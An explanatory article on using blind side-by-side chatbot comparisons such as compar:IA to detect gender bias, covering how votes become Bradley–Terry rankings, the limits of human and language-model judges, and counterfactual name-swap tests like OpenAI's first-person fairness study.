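# Detecting gender bias in chatbot answers by blind comparison

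## How a blind comparison of two chatbots works

In a blind comparison of two chatbots, a person puts the same question to both without knowing which chatbots they are, then reads the answers side by side. Companies and researchers use these comparisons mostly to learn which chatbot people like better. A reader can also use them to look for gender bias, meaning answers that leave out women who belong in them or reduce women to clichés. For example, a pupil might ask, "Who were the main actors of the French Revolution?" The question mentions neither women nor men and has no single correct answer. Any reply has to pick a handful of people out of thousands, so the reader can examine which names each answer includes.

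### The steps on compar:IA

The French government runs compar:IA, a free public website for such comparisons. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the site's own team, describes a visit in four steps. The visitor ticks a box agreeing to the reuse of the data and types a prompt, which is a question or instruction for a chatbot. The visitor needs no account and can ask anything. The site suggests prompts, but visitors use them in fewer than 6% of queries.

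Two language models (the programs behind chatbots) then each write an answer, and the page shows the answers side by side as Model A and Model B. Suppose that for the Revolution question, Model A lists Louis XVI, Mirabeau, Danton, Marat and Robespierre, while Model B lists the same five plus Marie-Antoinette and Olympe de Gouges, who published a Declaration of the Rights of Woman in 1791. The visitor can stop there or continue the conversation, for instance by asking both models about women's role in the Revolution.

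In the third step, the visitor gives feedback, either by reacting to individual messages or by voting for one of the two conversations as a whole. Visitors don't have to give a reason for their vote, so no one can tell from it whether Olympe de Gouges was a factor. The site displays the names of the models only after the feedback, along with a description of each and an estimate of the electricity used to generate the answers.

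In *Which AI is the most expert?*, Erkeletyan describes one visit to the site. The prompt, which Erkeletyan drew at random from the site's list, asked for arguments to justify a complete ban on AI. Both answers had three parts and cited energy consumption, job losses and the erosion of privacy. But Model A opened by remarking that the matter is disputed and closed with counter-arguments that the prompt had not requested, while Model B kept to the case for a ban. Erkeletyan correctly guessed that A came from a large company. It was Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. Erkeletyan also guessed that B was a small independent model, but B was GLM 4.7, a Chinese model about thirty times the size of A. The unrequested counter-arguments matter more than these guesses in a search for bias, because someone who read only Model A's answer could easily have taken them for a normal part of any reply.

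Visitors can also select the two models by hand, according to the step-by-step guide from Cnam, a French public institution for adult education (Cnam's *Compar :IA pour discuter avec deux modèles d’IA et croiser leurs réponses*). This can spoil the blinding, because the visitor then knows which two models are answering and, at best, does not know which model wrote which answer.

### Why an answer changes from run to run

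A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the prompt and the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots usually select tokens partly at random, with more probable tokens selected more often.

In an invented example, a model gives "Robespierre" a probability of 70% and "Olympe" 5% after the words "Danton, Marat and". Of the runs that reach this point (a run is one answer generated to a prompt), most will name Robespierre and about one in twenty will name Olympe de Gouges. The selected token becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so an answer that has named one woman may continue with a paragraph on women's political clubs that the other runs don't contain. *L'IA, comment ça fonctionne ?* (2026), a set of slides for French pupils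 from the Académie de Bordeaux, a regional education authority, includes a true-or-false item to which the correct answer is "false": a chatbot that gets the same request twice produces identical content.

Model A may rarely name women, or it may name them on most runs but not on this one. Separating differences between the models from differences between runs requires more than one list from each, so the same prompt has to be run repeatedly on both models.

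Answers vary with a model's set-up as well as by chance. Many chatbots work under a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of whatever the user types, and this could well ask for balanced lists of people. Termignon and colleagues report that on compar:IA, models with openly published weights at first ran without a system prompt, while commercial models typically had one. The team has since made its policy more consistent. Some hosting companies may also run a compressed, less precise copy of a model without disclosing it, and with commercial models the team cannot check whether other software has altered the reply. The name shown at the end of a visit therefore identifies a model in one particular set-up, and the same model may answer the Revolution question differently in its maker's own app.

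### What counts as gender bias in an answer

In *Analyser les productions d'un agent conversationnel*, a university exercise from 2025–2026, Hernandez defines bias in a language model as a tendency to treat people differently according to their group, including their gender. Judging a single text requires a narrower definition, under which an answer shows gender bias if it leaves people out or describes them differently because of their gender, when the facts the question asks about don't justify doing so.

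The verdict depends heavily on the last condition. If the question is who sat on the Committee of Public Safety, the body that governed France during the Terror, an all-male list is correct, because its members were deputies and women could not be deputies. A list of "main actors" is harder to judge. A historian who counts officeholders will name almost only men, but one who counts people whose actions changed the course of events has to include the market women of Paris, who marched on Versailles in October 1789 and helped force the king back to the capital. Whether Model A's list is biased depends on which of these standards the reader adopts, so the reader has to state that standard, the baseline, before the charge of bias means anything.

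Because Hernandez describes bias as a "tendency", one lopsided answer is not enough to call a model biased. Its answers must lean the same way repeatedly.

Bias can do two kinds of harm, which are easily confused. Representational harm comes from how a text portrays people, as when a pupil reads several answers about the Revolution and comes away believing that women only watched it. Allocational harm occurs when a decision treats people unfairly, for example when a program ranks a woman's job application below an equally good one from a man. A Council of Europe text on equality addresses allocational harm in hiring, pay, promotion and training. It warns that algorithms that decide strictly on data from a period of evident discrimination are unlikely to change anything.

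Cover letters written by language models fall close to the line between portrayal and decisions. Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024), in *Évaluation automatique des biais de genre dans des modèles de langue auto-régressifs*, examined 52,000 French and 2,500 Italian cover letters that seven models had written. Their tool searches for grammatical marks of gender, since French and Italian adjectives and participles often show whether the writer is a man or a woman. If a model writes in the masculine when the prompt leaves the applicant's gender open, that is portrayal, even though the letter is meant for an employer. Decisions are involved once a person or screening program treats applicants differently because of it. The Revolution question concerns only portrayal, since nobody gains or loses a job by the answer, and a blind comparison of history answers doesn't show how the same models would rank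 applicants.

### How training adds gender bias and removes it

A model learns the probabilities it assigns to tokens during training, which has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. If books and web pages on the French Revolution mention Robespierre far more often than Olympe de Gouges, Robespierre's name gets the higher probability in most contexts. *Sensibilisation des élèves à l’IA et à son usage pédagogique*, a two-hour lesson plan from the Académie de Versailles, teaches pupils that women who are scarce in the training data become invisible in the answers.

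The language of the training text probably matters as well. Termignon and colleagues cite a figure of 0.16% for the share of French in the training text of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. With so little French, even an answer to a question about French history, asked in French, may draw mostly on English text and reflect its writers' habits in choosing whom to mention.

Bias can also enter models in a less obvious way, through benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models. Ducel, Digoin-Caparros and colleagues point out in *Les benchmarks sont une source de biais des LLM* that developers also train models on these sets, so a skewed picture of the world in the questions can pass into the models. They audited three widely used sets.

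In the second stage, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate scoring program on the judgements, and direct preference optimization, which doesn't use one.

This stage can suppress bias. If the judges keep rejecting stories in which every doctor is a man and every nurse a woman, the model will produce fewer of them. Developers also correct bias in other ways, and the results are easiest to see in images. According to *Les biais des IA génératives*, a handout for teachers, requests for an image of a doctor now produce men, women and members of minorities in turn, whereas earlier systems showed only men. The handout adds that such corrections sometimes go too far and create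 new problems.

Preference training can also leave bias in place or make it worse. A judge comparing two lists of revolutionaries sees the names included but has to recall any that are missing. Termignon and colleagues note that people tend to favour answers that are longer, more confident or more heavily formatted, and that comparing two responses may fail to capture factual completeness. A list that leaves out a woman who belongs on it is incomplete in this way. If judges reward a fluent list of five men often enough, training will make such lists more common. This argument is based on how the method works. Testing it would require giving the same model the same history prompts before and after preference training.

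The French Ministry of Culture, which runs compar:IA with the state's digital directorate, DINUM, tells visitors that their votes go into a public dataset that can help refine future models. If Model A's list includes no women and a visitor votes for it because it is tidier, the vote still adds one data point in favour of lists without women.

### From Chatbot Arena to a public service

The format comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, which LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023. Visitors write their own prompt, read two anonymous replies and choose one. They can also declare a tie or reject both, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which describes 128,287 such comparisons among 53 models. Visitors almost never put the same prompt to different pairs of models. This does little harm to a general ranking, but anyone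 who wants to compare how all 53 models answer one question about the Revolution has to ask them again, because the archive doesn't contain a full set of answers.

The first version of compar:IA was based on Arena's code and kept its sequence, in which users enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models, vote, and then see the models' names. The French team adapted it for a general public that mostly writes in French by using plain wording and adding explanations and the electricity estimates. The site also publishes far more of its data than arenas usually do, leaving out only the roughly 5% of conversations in which an automatic filter detects personal information. In February 2026 it offered 104 models, 29 of them proprietary.

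Compar:IA opened in October 2024. Termignon and colleagues report that by 7 February 2026 it had received more than 300,000 visitors and collected over 600,000 prompts and over 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the material in French. The vote figure probably includes reactions to single messages. Termignon and colleagues count the two together in one passage, and the published files listed in the French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA* hold about 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions, nearly the same total in all. Science and technology is the largest subject, with almost 18% of the classified prompts, followed by education with 14%. Society and human rights accounts for 7%, and history is not among the fifteen largest categories.

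Since November 2025 the team has turned the votes and reactions into a public ranking by means of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every model a strength *s*, chosen so that the formula

P(A preferred to B) = *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>)

fits the recorded choices as closely as possible. A model with strength 3 should win three out of four votes against a model with strength 1. Everything that visitors liked or disliked about a model ends up in that one number, and no part of it isolates the treatment of women. A ranking for gender bias needs a task designed for the purpose, such as the one behind the leaderboard that Ducel, André and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing MascuLead*, built for languages with grammatical gender.

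Accounts of why the state built compar:IA differ slightly. Erkeletyan writes that DINUM launched it to demonstrate that conversational AIs are not neutral. In its paper, the team writes that the first problem was how to make French-language data available for training models while respecting copyright. The team now states two objectives, which are to collect prompts and preferences in French and to make the public aware of the diversity, biases and environmental impact of language models. Where the French Ministry of Culture specifies the biases, it names cultural and linguistic ones. The site's makers thus built it to collect preferences and raise awareness, not to measure gender bias. They also don't ask visitors for their gender, so nobody can tell from the data whether women and men vote differently on a list like Model A's.

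### Schools and Les Duels de l'IA

Much of the site's use is in classrooms. PIX, a national online service on which people in France test and certify their digital skills, has built compar:IA into its course on AI, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site that way in 2026. In the Versailles lesson plan, pupils spend 20 minutes using compar:IA to learn to look critically at an answer, check its facts and see how much energy it used. The remark about invisible women comes from a different exercise in the same lesson, in which a program is trained to tell dogs from cats. The Paris education authority also recommends the site for developing critical thinking, and Académie de Paris' *Compar:IA* lists reliability, linguistic diversity and environmental impact as the themes to raise.

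Groups can use a workshop format called Les Duels de l'IA ("the AI duels"). Participants discuss the two models' answers and technical specifications together, whereas a visitor at home votes alone. By early 2026, more than 1,400 potential facilitators had registered for the materials, and several hundred people had returned feedback forms. These numbers show demand for the format but don't measure whether participants get better at noticing bias. Discussion has one clear advantage over voting for spotting women left out of an answer, because participants have to say aloud what they see, and one person who knows about Olympe de Gouges can point out her absence to everyone else.

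In Hernandez's exercise, students look more directly for such gaps. They read ready-made answers from Qwen, Grok and ChatGPT, and they know which chatbot wrote each one. They first read answers to a neutral prompt, then answers to two versions of it with a specific context. One task is to say which people or ways of life never appear in the neutral answers.

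## What hiding the model's name achieves, and what a vote measures

Blinding means hiding information from judges so that it can't influence them. In a study of gender bias, three things are worth hiding: which model wrote the answer, whether the prompt mentioned a woman or a man, and what the study is looking for. Hiding each one protects against a different error. A site like compar:IA is designed to hide only the model's name.

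### Three things to hide from a judge

Hiding the model's name keeps its reputation from influencing the judgement. A reader who expects the worst of Grok may see a slight in a sentence about Marie-Antoinette but overlook the same sentence from a chatbot they like. Public comparison sites protect against this, but compar:IA does so only partly, because visitors can pick the two models themselves. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found in *What Wins a Vote?* that 19% of the French votes they analysed came from pairs chosen this way.

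Hiding the gender cue matters when the prompt contains one. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for two school references, one for Claire and one for Julien, and has judges rate how strong each one is. A judge who sees the names may take "conscientious" as faint praise for Julien and high praise for Claire. The result then mixes the chatbot's stereotypes with the judge's. The researcher can prevent this by replacing the names, the pronouns and, in French, the gendered endings before the judges read the references. A comparison site can't do this because the visitor who judges the answers also wrote the prompt. The question about the main actors of the French Revolution has no gender cue to hide, and the gender of the people in the answers has to stay visible because that is what the judge is assessing.

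Hiding the purpose of the study keeps judges from finding bias just because they were told to look for it. Most people who vote on compar:IA from home are blind in this sense by accident, because nobody has asked them to think about gender. But readers who visit the site to check whether answers leave out women know what they are looking for, and so do pupils in a lesson on stereotypes. It is hard to hide the purpose while asking judges directly about women. A partial remedy is to ask about several features of each answer, such as its dates, the causes it gives and the people it names, so that gender doesn't stand out.

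### How much a name changes the judgement

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested the effect of author labels on 556 people. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same story about a bus passenger in ninety-nine styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version for thirty of the styles, and participants chose which of the two passages fitted the style better. One group saw no author names and chose the AI text 55.3% of the time. A second group saw correct labels and chose it 47.8% of the time. A third group saw the labels swapped and chose it 61.5% of the time. All three groups read the same passages, so the 13.7-percentage-point gap between the second and third groups comes from the labels.

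The pattern is similar for advice. Participants in *Me vs. the machine?* rated the same ChatGPT advice as less effective, less authentic and of lower quality when they believed ChatGPT, rather than another online worker, had written it. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) separated the effect of the label from that of the real author. Advice labelled as human scored 3.91 for overall quality, and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60. The real author made about twice as much difference in the opposite direction, with AI-written advice scoring 4.05 and human-written advice 3.46.

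Two other experiments found no reliable effect. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories similar ratings whether the label named a human, an AI or nobody. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared 383 people who read informational texts marked as AI-produced with 391 who read them unmarked. The first group rated the texts' trustworthiness at 5.21 and the second at 5.38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the four kinds of text, informational texts are the most like a chatbot's answer about the Revolution, so a label may well have little effect on how readers rate such an answer.

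None of these labels distinguished one AI from another, whereas both answers on a comparison site come from AI models and only the brand differs. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested a closer case in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They had 403 American adults debate GPT-4o, introduced either as the American "DiscoveryAI" or as the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Before the debate, participants thought the Chinese version had less good will and integrity, but it changed their minds about as much as the American version did.

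*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) offered British participants a choice between a model with five stars for performance and a more economical one with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. Those who picked the three-star version were less satisfied (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and thought its answers were worse. But the label may not explain the difference, because participants chose it themselves, and people who choose the economical option might be harder to please anyway.

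The chatbots in both these experiments had invented names. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) used real brands, but its judges were chatbots. The share of Gemini's votes that went to text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% as the labels changed. People may react much less strongly, but hiding the name takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if the effect on a history answer is slight.

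### Style can give a model away

Readers guess who wrote a text, even when it carries a label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants who saw comments labelled as human suspected an AI because the writing was so polished, while others who saw an AI label inferred a human author from the typos. On a site that hides the models' names, a regular user of one chatbot may recognise its answers by familiar features, such as a cheerful opening or a closing offer of further help.

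Software can identify which model wrote a reply. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, trained to do this with many models' replies to the same prompts. Its accuracy was very high and fell only slightly when the words of each reply were shuffled at random. Word choice alone is apparently enough to identify a model.

Current chatbots can recognize text from some developers' models without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models and asked chatbots which company's model had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the eight other developers in the test, the best chatbots were right at most 35% of the time. They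 usually mistook texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for Claude's.

Hiding the model's name is a weak safeguard when a chatbot does the judging. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions and favoured their own, although they could not see who had written each answer. Showing them the names reduced this self-preference by only about 8%. The judges most likely favoured their own answers because the style was familiar.

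Human readers are probably far worse at naming models. Erkeletyan guessed two models on compar:IA and got one right, which is too little evidence to settle the matter. Researchers can easily check their blinding by asking the judges, after each comparison, to guess which model wrote which answer. If the judges do no better than chance, the blinding worked. If they do much better, the researchers should compare the good guessers' verdicts with everyone else's.

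### The argument from blind votes to bias

Suppose that the blinding works perfectly. It is tempting to conclude that, because the judges don't know the model, their votes reveal its bias. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Judges don't know which model wrote which answer.
2. Their votes therefore depend on the texts and not on the models' reputations.
3. When one text treats women worse than the other, judges notice.
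4. Judges who notice vote against that text, even if they like it better in other ways.
5. Judges' own ideas about women and men don't distort what they see.
6. So the model that loses the vote is the more biased one.

Blinding supports only the first two steps. The remaining steps before the conclusion are about how people read, and hiding the model's name doesn't make anyone read more attentively or fairly.

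A fault in an answer is hardest to notice when something has been left out. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another one. Some read an article with arguments on both sides, and the rest read roughly half of it, with the arguments for only one side. Those with half the article felt just as well informed and were slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 on a scale of 100, against 65). Their recommendations strongly followed whichever half they had read. A pupil who reads only Model A's list of five male revolutionaries is in a similar position, since nothing in the list shows that anyone is missing.

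A second answer can help. When Gehlbach and colleagues gave some of these participants the other half of the arguments, they recommended a merger about as often as the people who had read everything from the start. Model B's list could do the same for a reader of Model A's, provided that it names the women Model A left out and that the reader sees Olympe de Gouges as someone Model A should have included, not just as an extra. Consumer research suggests another remedy. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* describes broad evidence that people rely on the information in front of them, and notes that alerting them to missing information is an effective correction, but a request to pick the better answer doesn't alert them.

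Voters who notice a stereotype may not mind it. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate statements about women and men from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Twenty were biased statements from Google's autocomplete function, such as "Men suppress their feelings". Twenty others described well-established facts, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power. The facts got a median rating of 4 and the biased statements a median of 3, the neutral point. Telling participants that an AI had produced some of the statements didn't change their ratings of the biased ones. Participants did tell the two sets apart, but they typically didn't object to the stereotypes. The result might be different in a group with a more even gender balance, as 89 of the 122 were men. A neutral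 rating may show indifference, but it can also mean that someone finds a statement partly true or doesn't know.

Judges' own stereotypes are also a problem. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026), nine young people at a French university guessed people's gender from descriptions of their social circumstances. Five relied on stereotypes and four preferred neutral judgements. Nine people are too few to estimate how common either tendency is, but the split shows that a verdict could depend on who is judging.

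More votes don't necessarily solve this. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) analysed a task in which online workers judged which of two people was older, and estimated each worker's gender bias from their choices. On average the workers showed no clear bias against women or men, but individual workers leaned one way or the other. The estimates seem to reflect real differences between workers, because they were related to the workers' errors on pairs of a woman and a man but not on same-gender pairs. An average of zero can therefore hide judges who are wrong in opposite directions. If most judges share a stereotype, averaging will preserve it. *MOS-Bias* (2026), a paper on ratings of recorded speech, cites research in which simple averages masked large differences between demographic groups and tilted the result towards the majority's view.

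Judges may also disagree about what bias is. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports interviews with 25 chatbot users, one of whom said that what is "unfair to me may be fair to you." Some voters will think an all-male list of revolutionaries is accurate and others will think it is sexist, but the vote gives neither group a way to say so.

### How votes become ratings

A vote records which answer a reader prefers as a whole, which can differ from what the reader thinks of its parts. Participants in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) read two sets of notes on language that demeans disabled people, one by a human and one by an AI. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with both sets to a similar degree, but overall 43.9% preferred the AI's and 23.4% the human's. The paper links the difference to style and structure, which could also affect which of two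 lists of revolutionaries a reader prefers.

Rankings then turn thousands of these verdicts into Bradley–Terry strengths, with A's chance of beating B equal to *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>). Zilinskas and colleagues convert the strengths to a more readable scale:

rating = 1000 + 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*s*)

The strengths are scaled so that the average rating is 1000. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten-to-one odds of beating it.

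Suppose Model A wins 75 of 100 votes against Model B. The odds are three to one, so *s*<sub>A</sub> is three times *s*<sub>B</sub>, and A leads by 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(3), or about 191 points. If there are no other models, A has a rating of 1095 and B has a rating of 905. Now add a Model C, which loses to B by 40 votes to 60. B is 1.5 times as strong as C, which makes A 4.5 times as strong as C. The formula predicts that A would win 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%, of votes against C, although nobody has compared the two. The method suits arenas because such predictions let them rank a hundred models without matching every pair.

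But the same ratings can arise for different reasons. Suppose Model A's lists of revolutionaries are all male and Model B's always include women. In one case, 20 of the 100 voters choose B because it includes women, and the other 80 care only about layout and split 75 to 5 in favour of A. In another case, no voter considers whether women are included, and 25 prefer B's tone. A wins by 75 votes to 25 in both cases, which gives it a lead of 191 points, so you can't tell from the ratings whether a fifth of the voters objected to the all-male lists or none did.

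### What wins votes on compar:IA

Zilinskas and colleagues measured how strongly the look and wording of an answer are associated with winning. They took 137,293 French votes from the July 2026 release of compar:IA's data, leaving out ties. Some visitors kept chatting after they voted, so the researchers reconstructed the text that was on the screen at the moment of each vote. They then extended the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength, by adding the differences between the two answers in length, formatting, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The strengths are needed because some chatbots always write in bold and are also popular for other reasons. The version with all thirteen features, the joint model, covers 127,092 votes and 116 chatbots.

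Each result is the change in an answer's odds of winning when it exceeds the other answer by one standard deviation on a feature. The standard deviation measures how much answers typically differ on that feature. The last column shows the effect of each change on two answers that would otherwise be equally likely to win.

| Feature of the answer | Change in odds of winning | Chance of winning, starting from 50% |
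|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

Vocabulary variety here means the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens, so it barely depends on an answer's length. Each of these associations is modest. Even with all the features and the chatbots' identities, the joint model correctly classified only 64% of the votes it was fitted to, so much of what influences voters is not in the model.

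The features also overlap, since long answers tend to contain more bold text and more lists. The figure for bold text was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language to the equation. It also varied with the length of the exchange, from 15.8% when the visitor had sent one message before voting to 3.1% when they had sent several. Visitors decide whether to continue, so this doesn't show that a longer conversation makes people care less about formatting.

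In the Revolution example, Model B's list has seven names and Model A's has five, so if Model B wins, voters may have liked seeing Olympe de Gouges or may have liked the longer answer. Among answers shorter than the median, as a bare list of names would be, the association between length and winning was far stronger, at 44.6%. Extra names can also raise the measure of vocabulary variety, but that measure was still associated with winning, at 13.3%, when the researchers left out capitalised words as a rough way of excluding names.

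Zilinskas and colleagues call all of these associations, not effects. Bold text may sway voters whatever the answer says, or better chatbots may use it to organise their answers more clearly. Length is ambiguous in the same way, because a longer answer may be more complete. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that shows people the same content with different formatting. It's also impossible to tell from the data why anyone voted as they did, because this release doesn't include the reasons that some users give.

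The ranking depends heavily on which features the researchers adjust for. When they accounted for all the measured features, 36 of the 116 chatbots moved by ten places or more. gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public ranking now corrects for length and formatting by default, and on 27 July 2026 that correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. Comparisons with tests of ability didn't show that the adjusted rankings were more accurate than the raw one.

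For gender bias, the adjustment could even do harm. If an answer is longer because it covers the women's march on Versailles, correcting for length may remove some of the credit it earned by being complete.

### A specific question for every answer

A researcher could try to detect gender bias from the votes by adding the number of women each answer names to the equation. The result would show whether voters tend to favour answers that name more women, which is a fact about the voters rather than the models. The researcher would also have to count the women in every answer first, and those counts already show which model names more women, without any votes.

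Researchers testing for gender bias therefore need to ask judges about it specifically, instead of asking "Which answer do you prefer?" In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), judges read a definition of gender stereotyping and two stories about characters of the same gender and occupation, then said which story contained more stereotyping. A judge who thinks Story A is better written can still say it is more stereotyped, which a preference vote doesn't allow.

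Even this question has a drawback, because the judges have to choose one story. If both stories are full of stereotypes, or neither contains any, the judges' choice looks the same as it would if the stories really differed. It is safer to ask about each answer separately. For the Revolution prompt, the judge could record which women the answer names and what it says each of them did. This wording avoids the word "bias", which people disagree about, and draws attention to a possible gap that a voter might never think of. The judge should also record the total number of people named, since two women out of seven is a very different result from two out of forty.

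## Three kinds of comparison that answer different questions

Researchers look for gender bias with three kinds of comparison. Some compare two chatbots, some give one chatbot two versions of a prompt, and some make the chatbot itself choose between a woman and a man. A result from one of these designs is often weak evidence about what the others would find.

### The French Revolution in three designs

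In a between-model comparison, two models get the same prompt, as on compar:IA. If only Model B's list of revolutionaries includes women, the models treated women differently, at least on those runs. The reader can't tell why, because the models differ in their training data, their system prompts and much else. The comparison also misses omissions that both models share. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that six leading models wrote children's animal stories with almost no female characters. Someone comparing two of those stories might well see nothing wrong with either.

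A counterfactual pair consists of two prompts to one model that are identical except for a gender cue. A researcher could put the Revolution question to Model A many times, half the time with "Claire" stored as the user's name and half the time with "Julien". If Claire's lists regularly include more women, the name caused the difference, because nothing else changed. The cue can also concern the person the model writes about, as in the two school references for Claire and Julien. The test detects only unequal treatment, so a model that gives both users the same incomplete list of five men passes it.

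In a forced choice between groups, the model itself compares the options. A tester might tell it that a textbook has room for one more portrait from the Revolution, describe a woman and a man who both edited newspapers, and ask which to include. If the model picks the woman in nine runs out of ten, regardless of the order of the options, it favors women in that choice. This doesn't show whether the model would have mentioned her if she hadn't been offered as an option.

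| Design | What stays the same | What changes | Who compares | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between-model comparison | The prompt | The model | A reader | The models treat women differently |
| Counterfactual pair | The model and the rest of the prompt | A gender cue | A reader or a second model | The cue affects the answer |
| Forced choice between groups | The model and the facts about both people | The order of the options | The model under test | The model favours one gender when it has to pick |

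A single model could list only men, give Claire and Julien the same list, and still choose the woman for the textbook. All three results would be correct, although the model would look biased against women to a reader with a good baseline, neutral in the counterfactual test, and biased towards women in the forced choice.

### Swapping the user's name

OpenAI ran a very large counterfactual test on its own models, reported in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025). The study asked whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. "First-person" fairness means fairness to the person who is chatting, whereas most earlier work dealt with people assessed by a program, such as loan applicants. The question matters in practice because ChatGPT can remember names. At the time of the study, it had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

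The test had four steps:

1. The researchers collected the first messages of real chats. They ignored the later messages, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else.
2. A language model sorted the prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or giving career advice, within nine domains. Only about a third of the prompts fitted one of these tasks, so the researchers also analysed a random sample of all prompts.
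3. The chatbot answered the same prompt for a user with a name typical of women and for a user with a name typical of men.
4. GPT-4o, acting as judge, read both answers and picked one of three statements: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be one, or neither would. It didn't know who had received which answer, and it judged each pair in both orders.

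GPT-4o was also one of the six models tested, and chatbots tend to favour text in their own style. This is less of a concern here than when comparing different models, because both answers in a pair come from the same model.

Chance is a bigger problem. One user had asked for "5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes took it one way and sometimes the other. Even if names had no influence, some pairs would happen to give the woman teaching projects and the man engineering projects. The researchers therefore subtract the pairs that go the other way:

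score for a prompt = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reverse pair)

In an invented example, Ashley gets teaching projects on 60% of runs and Anthony on 20%. In a random pair of answers, the chance that she gets teaching and he gets engineering is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. The chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. If the judge calls every such pair a stereotype, the score is 0.48 − 0.08, or 0.40. If both users get teaching projects half the time, each of these pairs turns up 25% of the time and the score is zero. The overall result is the average score across all prompts. A single prompt can be a poor guide. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) report that changing "5" to "some" in this request made the answers equally distributed for both names.

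Over random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, which leaves the model the most freedom. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on stories, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. The judge found no significant difference in answer quality, including accuracy and clarity.

These rates are low partly because they average over requests such as maths problems, where a stereotype has little chance to appear. They also include only differences linked to the user's name, so if ChatGPT had left Olympe de Gouges out of every answer about the Revolution, the omission would still have scored zero.

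The researchers also compared the models before and after reinforcement learning. Across four models and several tasks, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. This is good evidence that such training can reduce one type of stereotype, but the comparison didn't test whether answers about history leave women out.

Some differences between the answers were not obviously harmful. When users asked for a story, the main character was more likely to be of the gender their name suggested. If Claire's story about the Revolution has a heroine and Julien's has a hero, one teacher may find that considerate and another may object that Julien never reads about women. The counterfactual pair shows that the name made a difference, but people still have to decide whether that difference is bias.

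### How far to trust a language model as judge

A chatbot can judge far more answers than people can, but its verdicts need checking. To check GPT-4o's verdicts on gender, Eloundou and colleagues had crowd workers on Prolific judge 50 pairs of answers under essentially the same instructions as GPT-4o. They also had workers judge pairs for racial stereotypes, with names typical of different groups. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the workers' average ratings (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship) and how often the two leaned in the same direction.

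| Groups compared | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

For gender, GPT-4o came close to the crowd's average rating, and women and men in the crowd gave similar ratings. For stereotypes about Hispanic users, it was not a good substitute for the crowd. Checking the judge on one kind of bias therefore doesn't validate it for another, even when the instructions are almost identical. Checking it on one question about gender doesn't validate it for other gender questions either. GPT-4o rated answers to women's names as simpler or less technical in 52–55% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference, but its ratings of such features matched people's only weakly.

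The choice of judge matters as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as GPT-4o on gender, with a correlation of 0.85, but the smallest Llama model reached only 0.26. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, but a researcher who uses a current one still has to compare some of its verdicts with people's, because agreement depends on the model and the question.

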